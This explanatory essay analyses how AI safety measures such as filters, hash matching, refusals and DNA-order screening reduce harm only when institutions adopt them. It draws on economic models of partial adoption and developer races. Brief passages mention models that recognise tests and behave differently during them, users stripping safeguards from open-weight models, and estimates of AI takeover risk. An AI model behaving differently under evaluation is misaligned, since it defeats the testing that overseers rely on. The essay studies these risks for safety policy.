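# How technical AI safety measures depend on institutional adoption

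## What it takes for a safety measure to reduce harm

A technical safety measure is a method that engineers build into or around an AI system to prevent harm. Examples include content filters, watermarks, tests before release and monitoring while the system runs. Such a measure protects people only where an organisation switches it on, uses it roughly as its designers intended and keeps it working. That organisation may be a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models), a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or work) or a platform that hosts AI-generated content. Adoption means that one of these organisations decides to use the measure and keeps using it.

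Specialists disagree about how much of the present danger from AI comes from a lack of safety methods and how much comes from not using the ones that exist. The answer matters to funders choosing between more research and more work on getting results adopted, and to governments deciding whether to wait for better science.

### From research result to reduced harm

Software that recognises known images of child sexual abuse is a useful example because the institutions around it are older than generative AI. The software computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from each image and compares it with a list of hashes from images that experts have identified as illegal. A company can run this check without having copies of the illegal images.

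Researchers and their funders first decide whether to develop a matching method. The method can't match any images until someone decides which ones go on the list. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, does much of that work. According to an essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, NCMEC's experts identify the material by reference to public law, and platforms then query its hash list through a programming interface. One group of experts can therefore serve engineers at many firms.

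With AI, the check can also be run on the images used to train a model, and either the dataset maker or the model developer can decide to filter them. For the related problem of intimate images shared without the subject's consent, the same Knight First Amendment Institute essay favours filtering by the dataset maker, who chooses the sources and can remove an image before it enters the dataset. Filtering once then covers every model trained on that dataset. A model developer who buys data can still require filtering in the contract.

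Next, engineers and product managers have to integrate the measure and decide whether a filter covers every route into and out of the product or only the most visible one. Because a newly generated image isn't on any list, they also need a classifier, a program that assesses previously unseen images. Deployers make the next decisions. A small firm that builds an image app on another company's model chooses how strict the filter is, who reviews flagged images and what happens to the account that made them.

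To maintain the filter, NCMEC has to extend the list and the developer has to run the filter again on each new batch of data. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so the developer can't control which ones stay on. Lawmakers can still regulate the platforms where images are shared. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to set up a process for removing intimate images, real or synthetic, once a victim gives notice, whatever the developer of the image generator did.

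Improving one link in the chain may change little. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes a hazard, the possibility of future harm, from the harm itself, and uses Hurricane Katrina as an example. After the levees broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Similarly, a developer who cleans one dataset reduces a hazard, but whether fewer people suffer abuse also depends on what the other developers, the hosts and the search engines do.

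In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe similar stages for AI as a whole. Invention is the development of new methods, innovation is the making of products, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the technology, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows. They expect delays at each stage. Their example is electric power, which produced little visible gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. Their account gives no reason to expect safety technology to avoid similar delays.

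### Efficacy, coverage and fidelity

Three quantities summarise the chain. Efficacy is the share of harm that a measure prevents where people apply it as designed. Coverage is the share of the relevant systems or uses to which they apply it. Fidelity is how much of the designed effect survives the way they apply it in practice. In the simplest case the share of harm prevented is the product of the three:

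harm prevented = efficacy × coverage × fidelity

Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful images when it runs as intended, 40% of image generators use it, and careless settings and outdated lists halve its effect. The filter then prevents 18% of the harm (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18). The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Case | Efficacy | Coverage | Fidelity | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
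| Starting point | 90% | 40% | 50% | 18% |
| Flawless method | 100% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Twice the coverage | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% |
| Full fidelity | 90% | 40% | 100% | 36% |

In this example, perfect efficacy would prevent another two percentage points of the harm, while doubling either adoption or fidelity would prevent another eighteen. These numbers are invented, though, and with different ones, improving efficacy can matter more. If a method stops only 10% of the harm but nine in ten developers use it, at 90% fidelity, it prevents about 8%. Full adoption and perfect fidelity would raise that to only 10%, whereas increasing efficacy to 90% would raise it to about 73%. If efficacy, adoption or fidelity is zero, the method prevents no harm.

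The formula rests on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that harm is spread evenly over the systems. If the careful companies adopt first and their 40% of systems account for only 10% of the harm, the filter in the example prevents 4.5% of the total harm. The second is that each system adds its own amount of harm, regardless of changes at the others. But a user refused by one image generator may open another, and for some harms a single careless actor can do all the damage. Models of partial adoption address these cases.

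A measure's efficacy can also be hard to know. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave physicians many false alerts. Epic had trained it partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in validation the tool was in effect detecting cases that physicians had already caught. This was a failure of efficacy rather than fidelity, since more careful use by the hospitals could not have made the tool accurate. A safety filter validated with a flawed test would likewise perform worse in use than the test suggested.

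### What makes organisations adopt a measure

A company may decline an effective safety measure because of its safety tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or loss of performance that comes with it. Governance mechanisms are arrangements that make organisations adopt such measures anyway.

The least binding form of institutional adoption is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that a company can usually break without legal penalty. In 2024, leading AI developers promised the White House that they would remove nude images from the training data of certain models, and payment companies promised to help cut off services to businesses that trade in abusive images. A frontier safety framework is a similar but longer document, in which a developer publishes its policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards.

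A standard is an agreed written specification against which someone can check a product or process. An audit is such a check by someone other than the staff responsible for the product or process. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on risk management draws on the work of political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who list four things that a rule-making or monitoring body needs: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. Companies tend to have the expertise and operational capacity but not enough independence, a weakness that Abbott and Snidal consider especially serious for monitoring.

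A law requires or forbids a practice and attaches penalties. A liability rule leaves the choice of precautions to the company and makes it pay if harm results. A purchasing condition means that a customer, often a government or a large firm, won't buy a system that lacks the safety measure.

These mechanisms affect different parts of the calculation. A commitment raises coverage only among the companies that sign it. An audit can raise fidelity, provided the auditor examines the running system. If the auditor examines only documents, the likely result is compliance on paper, where a company meets a rule's documentation requirements without changing its practice. Recorded coverage then rises without any reduction in harm.

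Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic that regulation can end a race to cut corners on safety. They observe that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, once cut corners because other people bore the consequences, and they hold that the race ends once regulation makes companies bear those consequences themselves. They concede that social media went differently, with researchers still disputing which harms the recommendation algorithms cause and regulators slow to act.

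### Whether research or adoption is the bottleneck

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), the computer scientist Stephen Casper, now at the Harvard Kennedy School, argues for putting institutions first. He criticizes the priority that AI safety researchers give to technical alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems serve their operators' goals. He argues that alignment would be enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems on society caused no catastrophe and the people in control of AI were reliably benevolent and responsible. Based on the history of engineering disasters, he thinks a future AI catastrophe is very unlikely to start with people who were following the best safety practices of their time. He compares AI to nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want but remains dangerous because of what they may want.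 He wants the field to work on government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters.

An alignment researcher replied in the comments that Casper had conflated two claims. He agreed that institutions are in bad shape, but not that better technical methods are therefore unnecessary. To avoid catastrophe from systems far more capable than people, he wrote, humanity must either never build them or both find adequate practices and get everyone relevant to follow them. He thought each of these very hard. He gave the example of high-containment laboratories, where some virologists work on dangerous pathogens with inadequate precautions, yet nobody concludes that inventing the highest level of containment was a waste of time. He wants some people to invent the equipment and make it cheap and easy to use, others to press laboratories to use it, and others to argue that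 the riskiest experiments should not happen.

Casper answered that he had never opposed alignment solutions, only the weight that frontier companies and their allies give them. He added that present alignment methods are, more likely than not, already good enough. This is where the two really part, and in the terms above it is a disagreement about efficacy. Casper's question about who causes disasters has force only if best practice works, since careful people avoid catastrophe at a high rate only when being careful helps. The researcher who replied expects future systems to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder, and if he is right, universal adoption of current methods would leave the worst risks in place. (A second commenter doubted that the institutional task is neverending at all: systems much smarter than people would, in his view, change the institutions themselves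 within a few decades.)

Charbel-Raphael Segerie, executive director of the Paris think tank CeSIA, restated the case for adoption in mid-2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He writes that best practices exist but companies and governments do not apply or enforce them. As examples, he cites developers' poor marks in independent ratings and the screening of synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences, which specialists have urged for years and which he says is still not mandatory anywhere. He also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris once expected that addressing misalignment would require deep new insights. He now describes about 40 known steps, none of which seems hard, but he also expects companies to be much less willing to take them than he once did. Segerie does not claim that known measures suffice for superintelligence,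 but he argues that applying them, above all incident reporting, is how anyone would find out where they stop working. He discloses that his think tank does the kind of advocacy he recommends.

Segerie's post includes a rare attempt to put numbers on the benefit. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had guessed that the risk of an AI takeover falls from about 45% in roughly today's conditions to about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt later commented on the post that he now expected a significantly smaller reduction, and Segerie revised the lower figure to about 19%. These estimates are one researcher's judgements. They also don't isolate the effect of adoption, because a slowdown would give researchers more time to invent new safety measures.

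Narayanan and Kapoor start from a very different view, that catastrophic misalignment is speculative, but reach a partly similar conclusion. They think technical safety research has already produced many ideas for preventing accidents, and that deployers and developers are primarily responsible for using them. They would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. A model has no way to determine whether a persuasive email it writes will be used for marketing or fraud, but email providers can scan for suspicious patterns and browsers can block malicious sites. Preventing misuse then depends on adoption by a wider range of organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences, which would give institutions time to adapt. That seems more plausible for hospitals than for abuse. Someone who wants to make sexual images of a classmate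 doesn't have to wait for an institution to approve the tool, so it may well spread faster than the safeguards.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest statement on the dispute. It presents the results of a May 2026 meeting. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of frontier developers and government safety institutes. The executive summary describes many recent AI incidents as preventable with existing methods, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt best practice. The conclusion adds that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives had not been enough. On child safety and image-based abuse, the document calls the science comparatively mature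 and identifies the binding constraint as "standardisation, adoption and safeguards that cannot be easily stripped out of systems". Making safeguards hard to remove is still partly a research problem, at least for open-weight models.

Bengio and colleagues exclude some severe risks from this verdict because, they write, current science does not adequately cover them. For these risks the missing factor is efficacy. Several developers report that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, and other companies are close to releasing similarly capable open-weight models, which lack effective safeguards. Some models can now recognise a test and behave differently during it, which weakens pre-release testing however many companies adopt it.

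The Singapore text is a considered judgement by many informed people, not a measurement, and its executive summary gives no number for the "many" incidents it mentions. It also doesn't independently confirm Casper's essay, since he was one of its three lead writers. But it considers each risk separately, which makes the disagreement easier to handle. People who argue for adoption with abusive images in mind can be right without contradicting people who argue for research with superintelligence in mind.

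There are several kinds of evidence on adoption. Researchers use formal models to derive what follows from stated assumptions about companies and their rivals, and run experiments in which people face simplified versions of the choices those companies make. Other industries have decades of records on how safety technology spread. For AI, the evidence includes surveys of what people believe, measurements of what developers and their products do, early studies of laws in force, and reports of incidents in which a known safeguard was missing.

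## Models of partial adoption

When only some organisations use a safety measure, whether it helps depends on how their efforts combine. Economists study this as part of the theory of public goods, which benefit everyone in a group, including people who contributed nothing. A lower risk of an AI disaster is a public good because a developer that spends nothing on safety still benefits when its rivals are careful.

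### How separate efforts combine

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. If xᵢ is the contribution of member i and X is the amount that everyone enjoys, the three rules are:

- additive: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

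In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates three models with the defence of a city. If the defence depends on the strength of a single wall, every builder's work strengthens it. If the wall varies in height, the defence depends on its lowest point. If there are several walls, only the highest one matters.

Varian then works out how much effort self-interested parties would make. Party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is P(X)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ, where P(X) is the probability that the system works. Each extra unit of effort raises P(X) by less than the one before, so a party stops adding effort when the cost of another unit equals its expected benefit, at vᵢP′(X) = cᵢ. Parties with a higher ratio of benefit to cost stop later.

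The party with the highest ratio therefore does all the work when efforts add up, and the others free ride. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by doing more than the least careful party, so the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone. Lower shared levels, even zero, are also stable, because no party can improve the outcome by changing its effort alone.

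A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose reliability is P(X) = 1 − e^(−X) and two firms each pay 1 per unit of effort. One values a working system at 10 and the other at 2. If efforts add up, the first firm alone brings reliability to 90%. Under the weakest-link rule, reliability is at best 50%, because the second firm stops there. A planner who counted both firms' gains and costs would choose about 92% in the additive case and 83% in the weakest-link case.

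Now suppose both firms value the system at 10. The weakest-link system can reach 90%, which is also what the planner would choose, while the additive system still reaches 90% against an ideal of 95%. This is the logic behind Hirshleifer's result that people tend to underprovide weakest-link goods less than additive goods, and best-shot goods more. A person whose own failure would make the whole effort fail has nobody to free ride on. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same ordering when they had people contribute in turn.

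That result depends on every party wanting protection. A company that bears almost none of the harm its product makes possible has a benefit-cost ratio near zero, and where the weakest-link rule applies, it keeps protection near zero for everyone. New entrants make this more likely. Varian shows that when costs differ, additive systems become more reliable as the number of parties grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with a low cost of effort. Weakest-link systems become less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone with a high cost of effort.

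The best liability rule also depends on the type of harm. For additive harm, Varian would make the party that can prevent failure most cheaply bear the costs to the others. For weakest-link harm, making parties pay regardless of how careful they were generally doesn't produce the right level of effort. A negligence rule can, because a court sets a standard of due care and only parties who fall below it pay. The standard also gives everyone a common level to aim for, which helps when several levels of effort are stable.

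### Independent accidents

Suppose that each of five developers has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, and that the accidents are independent. If pᵢ is developer i's chance, then

chance of at least one accident = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

With no safety measure, the total is 41%. If a measure cuts each adopter's chance to 1%, the total falls to 35% with one adopter, 13.5% with four and 4.9% with five. Each adopter lowers the total by six to nine percentage points, so the reduction is roughly proportional to the number of adopters.

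A harm that any one developer could cause is therefore not necessarily a weakest-link harm. Here, the risk falls by two thirds when four of the five developers adopt the measure, even though the fifth makes no changes.

Partial adoption helps less if the careless developer is also the most dangerous. Suppose four developers have a 5% chance each and the fifth has a 30% chance, and the measure again cuts any adopter's chance to a tenth. The total chance is 43% if no one adopts the measure, 31% if the four careful developers adopt it, and 21% if only the fifth does.

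The sorting also changes when an unprotected system is almost certain to fail. If each developer's chance of disaster is 95% without the measure and 1% with it, the chance of at least one disaster is still 95% when four out of five developers adopt it, and falls to 4.9% only when the fifth does, so the same formula now behaves like a weakest-link model. Some of the dispute about AI catastrophe is about how likely an unprotected system is to fail. The alignment researcher who answered Casper thought that everyone relevant would have to follow adequate practices, which makes sense if he expects very capable systems to go badly wrong by default. Someone who thinks of disasters as occasional accidents can expect much more from partial adoption.

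### Displaced misuse

People who want to misuse an AI system can choose which one to use. Suppose 100 such people are spread evenly over five providers, and four of the providers adopt a block that stops 90% of attempts. Of the 80 people who start with those four, the block stops 72 and lets 8 through. The 20 who start with the fifth provider all succeed. In total, 28 people succeed if nobody switches, 64 if half of the 72 move to the fifth provider, and 100 if all of them do.

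While at least one provider lacks the block, and assuming adopters run it as designed, the earlier formula gains a factor:

harm prevented = efficacy × coverage × (1 − share who switch)

The table compares accidents with misuse as more providers adopt the block. Under the table's assumptions, people who switch providers find one without the block, and people give up once every provider has it.

| Adopters out of five | Chance of an accident | Misusers who succeed if none switch | If half switch | If all switch |
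|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 35% | 82 | 91 | 100 |
| 2 | 29% | 64 | 82 | 100 |
| 3 | 21% | 46 | 73 | 100 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 28 | 64 | 100 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If nobody switches, each adopter prevents 18 successes. If everybody switches, the first four adopters prevent none and the fifth prevents 90. If half switch, the first four prevent 9 each and the fifth prevents 54.

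Hirshleifer's (1985) correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* gives a formula for such intermediate cases. It ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Equal weights produce the additive rule, while putting all the weight on the smallest contribution produces the weakest-link rule. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls the less extreme cases "weaker-link" goods. Most blocks on misuse are probably weaker-link goods, since some people will look for another provider and some won't bother. Researchers would have to measure how many people look elsewhere for each kind of misuse.

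### Open-weight models

If the fifth provider released an open-weight model with the block built in, a survey of developers would count all five as adopters. But users can remove the block, so effective coverage may be little better than four out of five. Withdrawing the model later would change little, because copies that people had already downloaded would still work.

When closed models block a misuse, how much of it moves to open-weight models depends on whether those models are good enough for the purpose. On common benchmarks, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an estimated 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Older models are good enough to make sexual images of real people, so a block on the newest closed model does little to stop someone who can run an open one. For tasks where only the most capable models help, few people can switch at first. Blocks on closed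 models can then delay misuse by some months, which is useful if somebody prepares other defences in that time.

Some safeguards persist in copies of a model better than others. Removing dangerous material from the training data is currently harder to undo than a filter on the model's answers, but developers have to do it before release.

### Screening of gene-synthesis orders

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order for laboratories. They can screen orders by comparing the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checking who the customer is. Screening is a possible safeguard against biological misuse of AI, because someone advised by any model, open or closed, would usually still need the physical material. But customers can choose among suppliers, so screening can also displace dangerous orders to companies that don't screen.

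Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders voluntarily. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security nonprofit, estimates that they hold 80% of the global market and infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the same 20% as an estimate by experts. But market share may be the wrong measure of coverage. A few large firms can hold most of the market while many small ones don't screen, and a person trying to avoid screening needs only one supplier that doesn't do it.

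Jason Gammack takes the weakest-link view in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, arguing that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. He runs a DNA company that screens its orders. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a provider who skips it may win the business. Gammack wants binding national rules, which would also impose the same costs on his less careful competitors.

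*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, rejects the weakest-link view. It argues that screening helps through deterrence and monitoring as well as refusal. If buyers can't tell which suppliers screen, any order carries a risk of investigation, and some people will never place one. The paper compares this to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. In cities that introduced LoJack, car theft fell sharply although fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

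IFP also worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model a would-be attacker who may be deterred, may encounter screening, and may try again after a refusal. In this model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% added almost no protection. Protection improved rapidly once coverage passed 50–60%, and IFP set a target of covering more than 80% of providers, measured by number of companies rather than market share. The curve resembles the half-switching column of the table more than either extreme.

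IFP's argument against a strict weakest-link model is sound as far as it goes, since a safeguard that deters some attackers helps even if it has gaps. The threshold is much less certain. IFP says there are no known cases of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, so nobody can check the model against real attackers. The comparison with car theft is also imperfect, because a professional thief runs the risk with every car, while someone planning an attack may need few orders. The benefit also depends on keeping secret who screens, which is hard to combine with a public certification scheme.

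The latest US policy on DNA screening is such a scheme. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House issued it on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers who screen their orders. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. In the terms used earlier, this is a purchasing condition with legal penalties. The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and suppliers who serve only them have little reason to pay for screening.

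Two bills in Congress could go further, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House. The Senate bill, which Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require all gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote in mid-November.

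The European Commission included screening in its proposed Biotech Act of December 2025. A committee of Austria's upper house was still debating the act as a proposal on 7 October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). IFP reported that, as of June, Britain had named mandatory screening a priority and New Zealand had introduced legislation.

Rules in one large market can raise screening coverage elsewhere. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US conditions for market access could spread screening abroad without a treaty. IFP gives the example of a German provider that began using a premium screening tool because customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. About 70% of gene-length DNA providers are in the United States, China and the EU, so a few governments could bring most companies under a mandate. If IFP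 is right, the pressing task is to get those governments to act, though the remaining companies could still undo much of the benefit if Gammack is right.

### Best-shot defences

Some defensive work needs only one competent team. If a developer finds a flaw in widely used software and writes a fix, everyone can use the fix, and a second team that finds the same flaw adds nothing. Research on safety methods is similar. One laboratory's better filter can make more effective protection available to every company. In economic theory, too little of this work gets done because each party would like another to pay for it, so there is a good case for public or shared funding.

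Users still have to install the repair. If a perfect repair reaches 70% of machines, the other 30% remain exposed, and attackers can search for them. Discovery follows the best-shot rule, but installation is additive at best and may resemble a weakest link, as when one unrepaired machine lets an intruder into a whole network.

### Sorting real measures

A measure's form depends on the setting, so the table lists the most plausible form for each measure and the fact that could change that classification.

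| Measure | Likely form | What could change the sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a deployer's product for ordinary malfunctions | Additive | Many products sharing one faulty model |
| Refusals and filters against misuse | Between additive and weakest link | How many refused users switch |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | Between additive and weakest link | Whether deceivers choose a generator without one |
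| Protecting model parameters from theft | Weakest link among developers of similar models | Whether the thief wants one particular model |
| Keeping very capable systems under control | Disputed | How likely an unprotected system is to fail, and whether others could contain it |
| Screening gene-synthesis orders | Disputed | Whether buyers can tell who screens |
| Finding flaws in shared software | Best shot | How many users install the repair |

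*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a formal model of control of very capable systems that is close to a weakest-link model. In it, the risk of a shared disaster depends on how far the more advanced of two firms has moved ahead of safety work, however cautious the other firm is.

### Correlated failures and changing behaviour

The accident formula assumes that failures are independent, but AI developers often use similar training methods, and many deployers build on the same few models. Suppose all five developers adopt an identical measure that has a 1% chance of failing and fails either everywhere at once or not at all. The chance of at least one accident is then 1%, lower than the 4.9% for independent failures. But the chance that all five fail together is also 1%, compared with one in ten billion for independent failures. If society could cope with one accident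 but not with five at once, universal adoption of a single measure can increase the worst risk.

For misuse, similar blocks have a different drawback, which is that once somebody publishes a way around a shared block, it works at every provider. But similar blocks also make it less useful to try several providers. If five providers' blocks each independently stop 90% of attempts, a person who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting past at least one. Identical blocks would keep that chance at 10%, since a request that fails at one provider fails at all of them.

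Fixed percentages also leave out people's reactions. Varian adds an attacker to his model and makes the chance of failure depend on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is less burdensome for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If it is less burdensome for the attacker, the defender has to make the greatest effort possible and still faces attacks. A filter that stops 90% of today's attempts may therefore stop far fewer after attackers adapt.

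Developers that adopt a safety measure may also respond by taking more risks, which economists call offsetting. A developer whose new measure cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to 1% per release may feel safe enough to release five products instead of one, which brings the chance of at least one accident back up to 4.9%. Rivals may also respond to one developer's caution by moving faster, so adoption by some developers can change the risk that others take.

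## Models of developers who compete on speed

A developer can believe that a safety measure works, want every company to use it, and still decline to use it. Suppose two companies are racing for the same market, and a measure would delay each company's product by three months. If both adopt it, neither falls behind and both face less danger, but a company that adopts it alone may lose the market. Economists and computer scientists have built models of such races to find out when competition prevents adoption and which rules or payments would help.

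### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple model in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team's precautions count against it. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

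In the two-team case, where each team knows the other's capabilities, the stronger team leads by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the weaker team has to accept a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth about s − Δ to the weaker team, while losing is worth s(1 − e), so it prefers to overtake whenever s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is greater than e.

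If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the other team's is 0.2. If both teams took full precautions, these would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the other team could then win by cutting its safety level to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The leader knows this, so it cuts its own precautions first.

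Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, better information about capabilities can also increase it. By contrast, in a 2022 model by Emery-Xu and others, making capabilities public usually reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

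### The safety tax and subsidies

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give the safety tax a mathematical form. Each developer buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety:

- performance = B × (compute for performance)^β
- odds of avoiding a disaster = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

The exponents α and β describe how well each kind of work scales with compute, and θ represents the safety tax. When θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. When θ is low or negative, safety requires little or no loss of performance. Jensen and colleagues suggest that this may happen where buyers reject unsafe products, as they probably would with self-driving cars.

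In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance, and a disaster harms every developer. The parameters α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to spending, and θ measures how much higher performance reduces safety. If one developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds rise by 19% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 16% if θ is 1.5. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. A general compute subsidy could therefore increase or reduce safety, and they note that researchers know far less about how safety scales than about how performance does.

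In the model, a large enough subsidy for one developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily low, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can take more care. A government that provided such a subsidy would be paying for something close to a monopoly. A smaller subsidy can make the outcome worse. Even subsidising the more safety-conscious developer often reduces safety if it is only somewhat more careful than its rivals.

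### Sanctions and rewards

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study a race between pairs of developers over many rounds. A careful developer pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing and moves at speed v, which is greater than 1, but loses everything with probability p. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing better. If the final prize is large compared with the earnings along the way, there are three possible results:

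- If p is below 1 − 1/v, developers are better off when everyone is careless, and carelessness spreads.
- If p is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), they are better off when everyone is careful, but carelessness spreads anyway.
- If p is above 1 − 1/(3v), carefulness spreads without any help.

When careless developers are 50% faster, the middle range runs from 33% to 78%. Han and colleagues see a need for incentives in this range. In their model, careful developers can slow down careless rivals, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or speed up other careful developers by sharing knowledge and staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

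Sanctions generally worked better in the middle range, sometimes even when they slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Rewards improved on ordinary careful behaviour only if they sped up the recipient more than they slowed the giver. At low risk, however, strong sanctions suppressed fast development that would have left the developers better off, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards while the risk is unknown and sanctions once it is clearly high.

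That recommendation is based on a model in which a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, and on a test for over-regulation that compares only developers' payoffs. If a disaster also harms customers or bystanders, caution is worthwhile at lower levels of risk, and the case for sanctions is stronger.

### Three developers in Gan's model

The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models developers who race for a prize and share a common danger. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends 5% of its compute on safety research and chooses once, for the whole period, how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

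In Gan's model, the danger in any month depends on how capable the systems are and how fast they are improving. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger from both. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level. In Gan's main scenario, the extra knowledge lowers the total danger by more than the extra time raises it. He measures the benefit of delay by how much another month of it lowers the cumulative hazard H, where the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

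In one model, a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as that business. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

Gan then asks how much a month of delay has to reduce the hazard before a developer accepts it. Under a common rule, all developers arrive later together and nobody's chance of the prize changes. The only cost is that money comes later, which Gan sets at r = 0.25% a month. A developer in a race requires a reduction of

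Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, κ is the effect of a month's lead on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. With three developers, κ at 7.5% a month and π at one half, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The first term is three times the discount rate because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. The second is the gain from taking the prize away from others. Together they make a racing developer demand 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as a common rule would.

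| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
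| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

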